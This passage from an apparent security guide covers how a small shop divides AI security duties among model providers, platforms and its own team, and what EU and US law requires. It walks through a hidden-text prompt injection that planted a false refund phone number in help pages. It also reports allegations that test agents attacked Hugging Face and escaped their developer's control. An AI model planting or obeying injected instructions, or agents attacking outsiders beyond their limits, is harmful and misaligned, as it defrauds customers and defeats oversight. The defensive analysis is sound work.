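| New filter or threshold | Attacks caught and honest requests flagged |
| New refund or spending limit | The worst-case script |
| No known change | A small fixed set, every week |

The shop runs the test weekly because a model's behaviour can drift after deployment even when nobody has changed the code (CoSAI, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0*, 2025). If the provider updates the model without notice, the test may be the shop's first sign of a change, so daily runs would be safer.

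### An incident in the shop assistant

A thief uses a support writer's stolen password to edit a help page about refunds. The thief corrects a spelling mistake and adds a sentence, in white text on a white background, that gives a false telephone number for delayed refunds. A second employee reviews the page as it appears on screen and approves it. The indexing software then copies the hidden sentence with the rest of the page. The injection filter does not flag the sentence, because it contains no instruction to the model and reads like ordinary help text.

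On Thursday a customer complains that the "refund line" asked for a card number. The team searches the logs for the telephone number and finds it in 212 answers.

| Stage | What the team can do alone | What it has to ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search the logs and list the affected customers | Have other customers reported the same text? |
| Containment | Save copies of the logs, page and index; then remove the page and cached answers, and block the number | Can the shop return to an earlier model version, if the model may be at fault? |
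| Diagnosis | Trace the sources and compare answers with and without the page | Did the model or its safeguards change this week? |
| Repair | Fix the indexing, the review process and the writers' logins | Can training make the model better at spotting such text? |

The team saves the evidence before it removes anything, because deleting the page could also delete the hidden sentence. If the team could not find the source within minutes, it would switch off the assistant and show the contact form instead.

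All 212 answers used the same version of the refund page. This alone doesn't prove that the page was the cause, because the system retrieves it for most refund questions. The team therefore asks the test copy 50 refund questions with the page in the index and the same 50 without it. The false number appears in 43 answers with the page and in none without it. A single clean answer would have shown little because, as Microsoft notes, the same prompt may produce a different answer tomorrow. If the team uses an AI tool to read the logs, it should run the tool in isolation, because CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too.

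If the number had kept appearing without the page, the team would have checked its other sources and the system prompt, and then suspected the model. With a hosted model, the team could switch to another version or supplier, but only the provider could examine the weights. A provider's ordinary support staff may not recognise strange answers as a security problem, so CoSAI recommends agreeing in advance on a security contact, the kinds of problem to report and a response time.

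The application team can make the repair without the provider's help. The indexing software now copies only text that a reader can see, and reviewers approve that extracted text instead of the formatted page. Ordinary code inserts telephone numbers from an approved list, and support writers need a second proof of identity to log in. The team adds the hidden sentence to its regular tests and watches refund answers closely for the next few weeks. It also has to warn the 212 customers itself, because the provider doesn't know who they are.

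## Assigning each control to a provider, platform or application team

The shop could fix the false telephone number on its own because it held the help pages, the index and the logs. If the model had been at fault, the shop would have needed the provider's help, and the two companies might have disagreed about who was responsible. A written division of controls settles that question in advance. Several organisations have published schemes for dividing controls, mostly adapted from cloud computing.

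### The cloud industry's shared responsibility model

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software, and they divide security with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". AWS calls its part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another, while customers protect their data, accounts and settings. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the division depends on the product. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare computing power and manages the operating system, applications and data. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program and has the fewest responsibilities.

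Much of this works for AI too. A model runs on ordinary servers, and whoever operates them has to patch them.

The cloud analogy fails for the model's behaviour. A cloud company's disk encryption works the same way whatever the customer stores, so each side can check its own part separately. A model's answer depends on both the provider's weights and the customer's prompts and documents, and it can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a hostile ticket succeeds against the shop's assistant once in 200 attempts. Neither side has broken a rule, since the provider can show that the model passed its tests and the shop can show that its prompt was sensible.

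Models also lack the settings that make it practical to divide security controls between a cloud provider and its customers. A cloud database lets the customer decide who may read each table, row or column, but AWS notes that a model has no such controls of its own.

### Five layers and eight roles

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May, adapts the cloud model of shared responsibility to AI. Contributors include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), so some of the companies whose duties it describes helped to write it. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The table shows how its eight roles fit these layers and who would fill each role if the shop rented its model through a cloud platform.

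| Role | Layer | Main duties | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model provider | Train and test the model; publish its weaknesses | Model provider |
| Model serving | Platform | Run the model securely; check that nobody has altered it | Cloud platform |
| AI platform provider | Platform | Secure the infrastructure; supply identity tools | Cloud platform |
| Agent platform or framework provider | Application and platform | Supply the software through which agents plan and use tools | None, because the shop wrote its own |
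| Application developer | Application | Validate input, filter output, control access | Application team |
| Data provider | Information | Check data quality and record its origin | Support writers, for help pages |
| System governance | Business and usage | Set rules, accept risks, plan for incidents | The shop's managers |
| System users | Business and usage | Follow the rules and report problems | Customers and staff |

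In a public product, no control should depend on the last role, because the shop can ask customers to follow its rules but a thief will ignore them.

The framework's central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In project management, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For plugins and data connections, for example, the framework makes the developer accountable and the deploying organisation responsible, while everyone else supports them. Having a single accountable party is useful because two companies that are both accountable for a control can each assume the other is looking after it.

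### How accountability shifts as agents gain autonomy

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 agents, which only provide information, to L5 agents, which make decisions across several areas without supervision.

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Carry out or start every action | The user or deploying organisation |
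| L2–L3 | Approve plans, or watch the agent work within limits | The application developer |
| L4–L5 | Handle exceptions, or review the results afterwards | The developer and the agent platform together |

It makes sense for accountability to shift to the developer as agents become more autonomous, because a person who starts each action can decide against it, but only its software can stop a highly autonomous agent. The developer becomes accountable at L2, even though a person still approves each plan. This fits Anthropic's finding that most people approve a dangerous command after a series of harmless ones.

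Higher levels also require more evidence. At L2 and L3, organisations should test every quarter that a person can override the agent. At L4 and L5, they should test the off switch every month or after each deployment.

The shop should classify each of its assistant's actions separately, because one level for the whole agent is too coarse. The assistant pays refunds of up to £50 on its own, which resembles L4, but staff approve larger ones, which is L2.

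The rule for L4 and L5 also breaks the one-party principle, since it makes two companies accountable for the same behaviour. The coalition's example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a bank is more useful because each party is accountable for a different component, which an investigator can check separately. The agent platform is accountable for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the bank for the business rules and for deciding when a person steps in.

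### Where the framework contradicts itself

A matrix in the framework shows who is responsible for each of the five layers under four operating models: SaaS, PaaS, agent platforms and IaaS. Each of the 20 combinations has one entry for the customer and one for the provider. The provider's entry is always "provider-managed", which the legend defines as something the provider "owns and operates". In seven combinations, the customer's entry is "customer-owned", defined as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider, so the two entries contradict each other if they refer to the same thing.

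In another 11 combinations, the customer's entry is "shared". This is easier to defend because a layer contains many components, which can have different owners. The framework's more detailed tables cover 17 components, each with exactly one accountable party. The seven contradictory entries probably mean only that the provider runs its own part of the layer. Under IaaS, for instance, an appendix makes the customer responsible for the AI application and the provider responsible for the access controls on the infrastructure beneath it. A team dividing work should use the detailed tables and ignore the matrix.

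The detailed tables also need checking. They list the model provider as accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer as responsible for doing it. If the shop chooses the training examples and the tuned model then stops refusing harmful requests, the provider can hardly be held accountable for the result. The shop should be accountable for its examples and for testing the tuned model, and the provider for the fine-tuning service.

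### The framework's prompt injection case

The Coalition for Secure AI applies its framework to a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It gives each party a different duty:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolating customers from each other, which limit how far the damage spreads.
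- The application developer answers for safeguards, input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read and having an incident plan.

This division is consistent with the four questions for placing an attack, because each party is responsible for something it can change. It also lets the parties ask several smaller questions about which controls failed, instead of arguing about whose fault the incident was.

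Some of these duties are easier to test than others, though. Suppose a thief's ticket makes the assistant reveal another customer's address. The shop, which is both developer and deploying organisation, can see in its logs that the access control failed. But every current model is susceptible to injection to some degree, so one successful injection doesn't show that the provider did anything wrong. A provider could also meet the duty to document weaknesses by admitting that injections sometimes work. The application team will probably get most of the blame, partly because its failures are easier to prove. Agreeing beforehand on a measure, such as a maximum injection success rate on a named test, would help.

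The coalition also divides responsibility by type of text. On a PaaS product, the customer is responsible for user input and the system prompt, the agent platform for planning and tool-calling prompts, and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. Responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared", which is a serious gap because indirect injections often arrive in them. The shop can close this gap by making support writers accountable for the text of help pages and the application team for what enters the index.

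The framework sets no penalties for a party that fails in its duty. The coalition leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their contracts. That is reasonable for a voluntary document, but if a provider fails to carry out a control assigned to it, the shop is owed compensation only if a contract or law requires it.

### How other schemes divide the same controls

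Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry non-profit) and AWS have their own schemes. The table compares them on three controls for a team that builds on a hosted model.

| Control | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft | Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering hostile text | Developer for input validation; model provider for content filtering | Microsoft at the platform; customer in the application | Every provider, for its own part | Customer plans for it through threat modelling |
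| Deciding who can see which record | Developer enforces access; deploying organisation classifies data | Customer | Application provider | Customer's application |
| Restricting tools | Agent platform mainly, with the developer's support | Customer's application | Every provider, for its own part | Depends on autonomy; no party named |

The schemes all make the application side responsible for controlling access to records, since only that side knows which customer is asking. An application team can accept that job, but it should expect to negotiate over filters and tools, where the schemes differ and several parties can each do something useful.

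Microsoft divides AI responsibilities into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application, and its use. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. Microsoft puts a safety system in both the platform and the application. The platform's system filters harmful inputs and outputs, while the application's system inspects the content that goes into the prompt and the traffic with plugins and data sources. Because each system has its own owner, this division satisfies the one-party principle better than a single entry marked "shared" would. The boundary is less clear for the model itself. For PaaS products, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration.

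The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer, with 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It includes a column for ownership and 320 questions for assessing suppliers or oneself. Many of the controls are ordinary IT controls, because the matrix includes all of the alliance's cloud controls. It has five roles: model provider, application provider, cloud provider, AI customer and "orchestrated service provider", which runs a platform that connects and governs models.

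The guidelines for application providers, released in June 2026, apply input validation, output validation and sandboxing to every role except the AI customer. Each provider handles its own part, so an application provider isolates the plugins in its own product. This is realistic, but it leaves unclear which of two companies has to catch a hostile ticket. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves that decision to the companies and requires each organisation to document who owns each control. An article from the RSA Conference uses similar roles but divides them more sharply, giving prompt filtering and input validation to the application provider and safeguards during operation to the orchestrated service provider.

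One control in the matrix, AIS-15, directly addresses the cause of prompt injection by requiring mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and system instructions. Suggested methods include marking the boundaries between them and labeling data. These methods help but cannot guarantee a clear distinction. Even if an auditor confirmed that the shop labels every ticket correctly, a hostile ticket could still work. The shop should therefore record AIS-15 as a control that makes attacks rarer, and keep its limits on refunds in place.

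AWS's two matrices sort products rather than dividing duties between companies. The first has five scopes, based on how much of the model a business owns. The shop's assistant belongs to Scope 3, which AWS illustrates with a support chatbot that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The second, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has four scopes, from read-only agents to ones that start work by themselves, and describes how controls such as identity checks, memory protection and logging should expand as agents become more autonomous. This matrix helps a team decide how strict its controls should be, but not who should supply each one. In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI noted that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI.

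These schemes are more detailed than Google's creator and consumer labels, but none can be copied directly into a contract. The coalition's component tables are the best starting point for choosing owners, and the alliance's questionnaire is more useful for finding forgotten controls.

### Disputes over reports of prompt injection

A written division of responsibilities matters most when somebody reports a problem and no company accepts responsibility for it. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a member of a security company describes how its researchers reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false material in a system's memory. The vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself,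 but considered prompt injection, website flaws, browser security and user error "out of scope".

The vendors' main reason was that these attacks were either social engineering, which tricks a person, or misuse by the user. The article concedes that this position may be technically defensible. An email program isn't at fault when its user believes a fraudster. There is also a practical argument for the vendors' position. A vendor can fix an ordinary flaw and close the report, but can't promise that a model will never follow another injection. If every successful injection counted as a separate flaw, the list of flaws would keep growing.

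The argument is much weaker when the vendor also builds the application. The maker of an AI browser can restrict what the browser's agent does after reading a hostile page, even if the model is still easy to fool. The faked-click flaw in Claude for Chrome was a fault of this kind. A vendor can reasonably decline to treat one odd answer as a flaw, but it should accept a report showing that an injection crossed a boundary the product was supposed to enforce.

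The vendors' definition also conflicts with the coalition's framework. It covers the model but excludes prompt injection, while the framework makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection. An organisation that relies on the framework could find that its provider's reporting programme rejects reports of prompt injection.

The article doesn't name the vendors or tools or say how many reports there were, and it presents only one side, so it can't show how common such refusals are. Its proposed division gives vendors duties such as sandboxing and "model integrity" but doesn't mention prompt injection, so the same dispute could still arise.

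### Writing the division down

A team can make its own division in six steps:

1. List the controls the product relies on, and describe each as something a person can change. "Prevent prompt injection" is too broad, whereas "retrieve only the logged-in customer's tickets" is specific enough.
2. Name one owner, meaning the party that answers for the result. If two names seem right, split the control.
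3. Write down the evidence that would show the control working, and how often the owner has to produce it. For a control that only makes attacks rarer, name a test and a limit.
4. Set a notice period for changes, based on how long the other side needs to test and adapt.
5. Name an incident contact and a response time.
6. Act out one incident with everybody in the table, and correct any row where people disagree about who acts next.

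A supplier is accountable for a control only once it has agreed to be, in a contract or at least in its published terms. Until then, the application team should treat the control as missing, even if the team's own table lists the supplier as the owner.

The 30-day notice period in the fourth step gives the shop time to test a new model version and fix any problems. Suppose the shop needs five working days to repeat all its attack tests and up to ten more to fix the problems found. The work would then take up to three weeks, leaving a little over a week to spare. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the shop should accept same-day notice for them and run its small fixed set of tests at once.

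### Six rows for the shop assistant

The table covers a case where the shop rents its model through a cloud platform. The time limits are invented, but a team might request similar ones.

| Control | Owner | Evidence | Notice of changes | Incident contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model resists injected instructions | Model provider | Results of a named injection test for this version, with the number of attempts and the safeguards used | 30 days for a new version; same day for urgent fixes | Provider's security team; reply within one working day |
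| Other customers cannot reach the shop's traffic | Cloud platform | Yearly independent audit report and summary of break-in tests | 30 days for a new subcontractor or location | Platform's security desk; reply within four hours |
| Assistant retrieves only the logged-in customer's records | Application team's lead engineer | Weekly test in which one invented customer requests another's records | Retest before any release | Engineer on call; 30 minutes |
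| Code enforces refund rules and limits | Payments engineer | Worst-case script, run after each change | Finance gives five working days' notice before raising a limit | Payments engineer on call; 30 minutes |
| Help pages contain only approved text | Support manager | Approved text of each page, with author and reviewer | Two working days for a new type of page | Support manager; one hour |
| Staff can switch off the assistant or its refund tool | Operations manager | Monthly test of the switch | Tell support staff before changing the procedure | Operations manager on call; ten minutes |

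Four of the six owners work for the shop, as expected from the evidence on access. Only the first row's control is probabilistic, so its evidence needs the most detail.

The owner of a control may still depend on somebody else. In the refund row, the payments engineer answers for the code that enforces the limit, but the finance department chooses the limit. If finance raises it to £500 without notice, the possible loss grows tenfold even if the code works perfectly. The shop might therefore add a seventh row that makes the finance manager accountable for the amount.

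The contacts also need testing, because a team will miss a four-hour limit if nobody reads messages sent after five o'clock until the next morning. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends naming a backup for each contact and updating the list when people change jobs.

### The contract terms this requires

The first two rows depend on other companies, so the shop needs contract terms to support them. AWS advises customers who use a model through a cloud service to check both the service's terms and the model provider's. A promise from the platform about its servers may not cover the model's behaviour. The shop needs terms on:

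- **Versions.** The supplier keeps a named version available, gives notice before changing or withdrawing it, and reports when a different model answers some requests. Without the last part, a safeguard that passes requests to an older model could change the shop's risk while the version number stayed the same.
- **Evidence.** The supplier provides the agreed test results and audit reports for each version or year, and says whether its injection classifiers cover requests through the API.
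- **Testing.** The shop may attack its own application, including the rented model, without breaking the supplier's rules against misuse.
- **Reports.** The supplier accepts reports of prompt injection through a named channel and replies within a fixed time, even if its public programme for reporting flaws excludes them.
- **Incidents.** Each side tells the other about a compromise by a deadline and preserves the relevant records. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that contracts state who owns and keeps incident data. It also advises application providers to record the model version and the details of each API call, which the supplier needs for its own investigation.
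- **Remedies.** The contract states what follows from a broken promise, such as a repair deadline, a payment or the right to leave without a penalty.

The shop also has to compare these terms with its promises to others. Suppose it has promised its payment company to report a data leak within 48 hours of anyone in the supply chain discovering it. If the platform has 72 hours to tell the shop, the shop could break its promise before it hears of the leak. The remedy is to put the stricter deadline in the supplier's contract too, which the alliance calls "flowing down" requirements. The law also sets some duties and deadlines, regardless of the contract.

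A small shop usually can't negotiate with a large provider and has to accept its standard terms. It can still use the table to find what is missing, by filling in the first two rows from what the provider and platform have published. If the provider promises no notice of changes, the shop writes "none" and runs its fixed tests every day instead of every week. If nobody promises to answer injection reports, the shop plans to contain such incidents alone, by switching off the refund tool or moving to another model. If the platform doesn't promise to keep its customers separate, the gap is harder to fill because the shop has no control of its own there, but it can send the platform less personal data or choose a different one.

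## What the law requires of model providers and application builders

A company too small to negotiate with its model provider can still benefit from the provider's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to companies by role. The US Congress has passed no equivalent, so US courts apply older rules on negligence, deception and contracts. In both places, the company with the legal duty sometimes cannot change the relevant part of the system.

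### Provider or deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 3, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes.

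A team that builds an assistant on a rented model is a provider under the Act, though it can easily mistake itself for a deployer because it didn't train the model and "deploys" it in the everyday sense. The team develops an AI system when it adds a system prompt, retrieval, tools and a chat window. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so the team is a provider even if it never sells the assistant to anyone. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms in *Actors* that a company is a provider when it integrates somebody else's model into its own system. The Act's term for such a company is "downstream provider".

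The shop is also the deployer, because it uses the assistant to serve its customers. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The shop would be only a deployer if it bought finished support software and ran it under the vendor's name.

The Act applies to the shop only if the shop serves the EU market. RTR lists signs of this, such as where a seller delivers and which languages and means of payment it offers. A website that people in the EU can open is not enough on its own.

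### Which duties apply when

The duties under the EU AI Act depend on a system's risk. The Act bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" systems closely, and requires some other systems, including chatbots, to be identified as AI. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85 percent of systems would face no requirements.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The last two rows below show the new dates, taken from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Older guides often still give the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

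| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as some in employment and education |
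| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to apply only once technical standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, was still writing guidelines on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility. A company that prepares early therefore has to interpret some of the rules itself.

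### What model providers owe the companies that build on them

The provider of a general-purpose model has to give documentation to companies that build on it, without waiting for a request, and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
- its technical specifications
- how to integrate it
- the type, origin and curation of its training data.

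This partly explains where a supplier's data came from. The Commission's list doesn't include injection tests, searches for backdoors or advance notice of new versions. A customer could argue that a high rate of successful injections is one of the "limitations" the documentation should help it understand, but a contract that names a test is much safer.

The provider of an open-weight model doesn't have to give builders any documentation if the licence is free and open, the weights are public and the model poses no systemic risk. It still has to publish a summary of the training content. A team that runs such a model can inspect and test the weights itself, but may know less about their origin than a customer of a hosted model.

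Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders and thieves.

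This security duty should make it harder for an intruder to replace the shop's model with a tampered-with one. It doesn't require the provider to make the model ignore malicious instructions in a ticket. The provider sends its incident reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, so the shop needs a contract term if it wants the provider to tell it about a break-in directly.

Customers may also find it hard to tell which deadline applies to their model. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. A newly named release may therefore have until August 2027 to comply if the original was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders may lack the technical details to check this.

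### Security duties for high-risk systems

The shop's support assistant isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering questions about orders or paying refunds. The list does include ranking job applicants. If the shop also built a tool on a hosted model to do this, then from 2 December 2027 it would have to meet the security requirements in *Article 15* of the European Commission's edition of the Act.

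Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system has to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The general requirement presumably also covers prompt injection, which this list doesn't name, so the shop would have to deal with applicants who hide text in their résumés.

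The shop, as the system's provider, has the duty to counter data poisoning, although only the model provider can clean the training data. To address this mismatch, *Article 25* of the European Commission's edition of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the models are open-source.

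This gives the shop a stronger position than it has in an ordinary purchase, but a model provider can still decline to supply companies that build high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding rules for models with systemic risk. The word "appropriate" is an obvious difficulty, since nobody can guarantee that a language model will resist every injection.

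A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system to a high-risk one. For example, if the shop bought a general chatbot and used it to rank applicants, the shop would become the provider, and the vendor would have to share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing.

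But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the shop with all of a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs. A team should check the terms for that sentence before it changes what a product is for.

Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. The main one for security is to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission expects this oversight to be effective. A company could appoint a well-trained reviewer and still not meet that expectation, because the reviewer could fail as most of the developers in Anthropic's approval study did.

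### When fine-tuning makes a team a model provider

Under the Commission's test, a team that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

If a team cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

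The shop would be nowhere near either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or perhaps 10,000 support conversations:

- Computation used: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.
- Lower threshold: 10^23 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

The shop could do almost 8,000 times as much fine-tuning before reaching even the lower threshold. A team that crossed it would have to document its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

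This guide measures effort, but a small effort can greatly affect safety, as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. If the shop's fine-tuned model stops refusing harmful requests, the shop probably still won't count as a model provider, even though it caused the change and is the only company likely to notice it.

The one-third guide could also change. The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

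### The shop assistant's duties under the Act

The shop's main duty for its support assistant is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that this duty falls on the provider of any system meant to interact with people, including chatbots and agents. The shop, not the model provider, is therefore responsible for telling customers.

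The label "support assistant" doesn't adequately notify users that they are dealing with an AI system. According to DLA Piper (2026), vague references to an "assistant" and general banners about AI on a website are not enough under the Commission's guidelines. The notice can be omitted only when there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is a machine, and a consumer helpdesk chatbot doesn't meet that standard. A sentence at the start of each chat, such as "You are talking to an AI system", should be enough.

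The shop may also have to mark the assistant's text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It can rely on marks that the model provider adds, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the shop must show that they work. Here, too, the shop's duty depends on something only the provider can change.

| What the shop does | Role under the Act | Security duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
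| Builds the support assistant on a hosted model | Provider and deployer of a system | None specific to this system |
| Fine-tunes that model on 10,000 conversations | The same; not a model provider | None specific to this system |
| Buys finished support software under the vendor's name | Deployer | None specific to this system |
| Builds a tool that ranks job applicants | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Article 15 and human oversight, from December 2027 |

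None of the current duties makes the support assistant harder to attack. The AI Act's security rules don't apply to the assistant, so they wouldn't stop the shop from letting it pay unlimited refunds and read every customer's tickets. Data protection law would still require the shop to keep personal data secure, but the £50 refund cap, one of the shop's most valuable controls, is voluntary.

The Act has no separate category for agents either. The European Commission applies the ordinary rules for systems and models to them, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

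### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but a customer who loses money has to seek compensation under other laws. For now, these are mainly general laws, including those on contracts, negligence and defective products. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules.

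A Canadian case shows how general law can apply to a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

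In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and that a customer had reasonably relied on them and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

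The case concerned misleading information and involved no attack. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The decision doesn't address whether a company can recover its loss from a technology supplier. Business Law Today points out that the decision comes from a tribunal rather than a court, although it is a useful warning to companies that use such tools.

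Similar reasoning could apply to the thief's false refund number. A customer who lost money by calling it would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the shop's answer and that the shop had been careless. The reliance seems likely to count as reasonable, but carelessness would be harder to prove, because a thief planted the number in hidden text and an employee had reviewed the page. The shop's review records and logs would be important evidence. A thief who tricks the assistant into promising a refund would have a much weaker claim, because it isn't reasonable to rely on a promise obtained by deception.

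The shop's position is more difficult if the fault is in the model. Suppose a backdoor makes the assistant give false safety advice and a customer is hurt. The shop could not have cleaned the training data, but the advice appeared on its website, so the customer would probably sue the shop first. The shop could argue that it had checked its supplier and tested the assistant. If it lost, whether it could recover the money from the model provider would depend largely on their contract.

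### Existing law in the United States

US companies also divide losses between themselves mainly by contract. A contract between the shop and its provider generally doesn't bind an injured customer, who can still sue under general law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged risks to the public. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the claims include negligence, strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness), deceptive practices and public nuisance, all of which existed before generative AI.

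California's case is closer to AI security. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs and monitored its experiments poorly. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

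OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is pending, and the allegations are unproven.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case will test how far a developer has to protect outsiders from its models. But the state's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so a victory wouldn't directly decide whether a developer owes negligence damages to a company like Hugging Face.

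The case may also offer limited guidance on dividing responsibility between a model provider and an application team. OpenAI built the models, chose their tools and ran the test, so no other company's permissions contributed to the attack. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices may matter more to application teams. If it succeeds, providers will have a stronger reason to make sure their published security statements are true.

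### Proposed US liability rules

Some members of Congress want a specific rule for harm to third parties, but neither of the two proposals described here is law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of one on 19 November. It has since become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The other is the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, which would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by outsiders (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

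A rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft would suit the Hugging Face attack, because the developer controlled everything that went wrong. It is harder to apply to the shop's original assistant. If a hostile ticket makes that assistant email a customer's address to a thief, the model provider didn't intend the action, but the shop gave the assistant the address and a tool that could email anyone.

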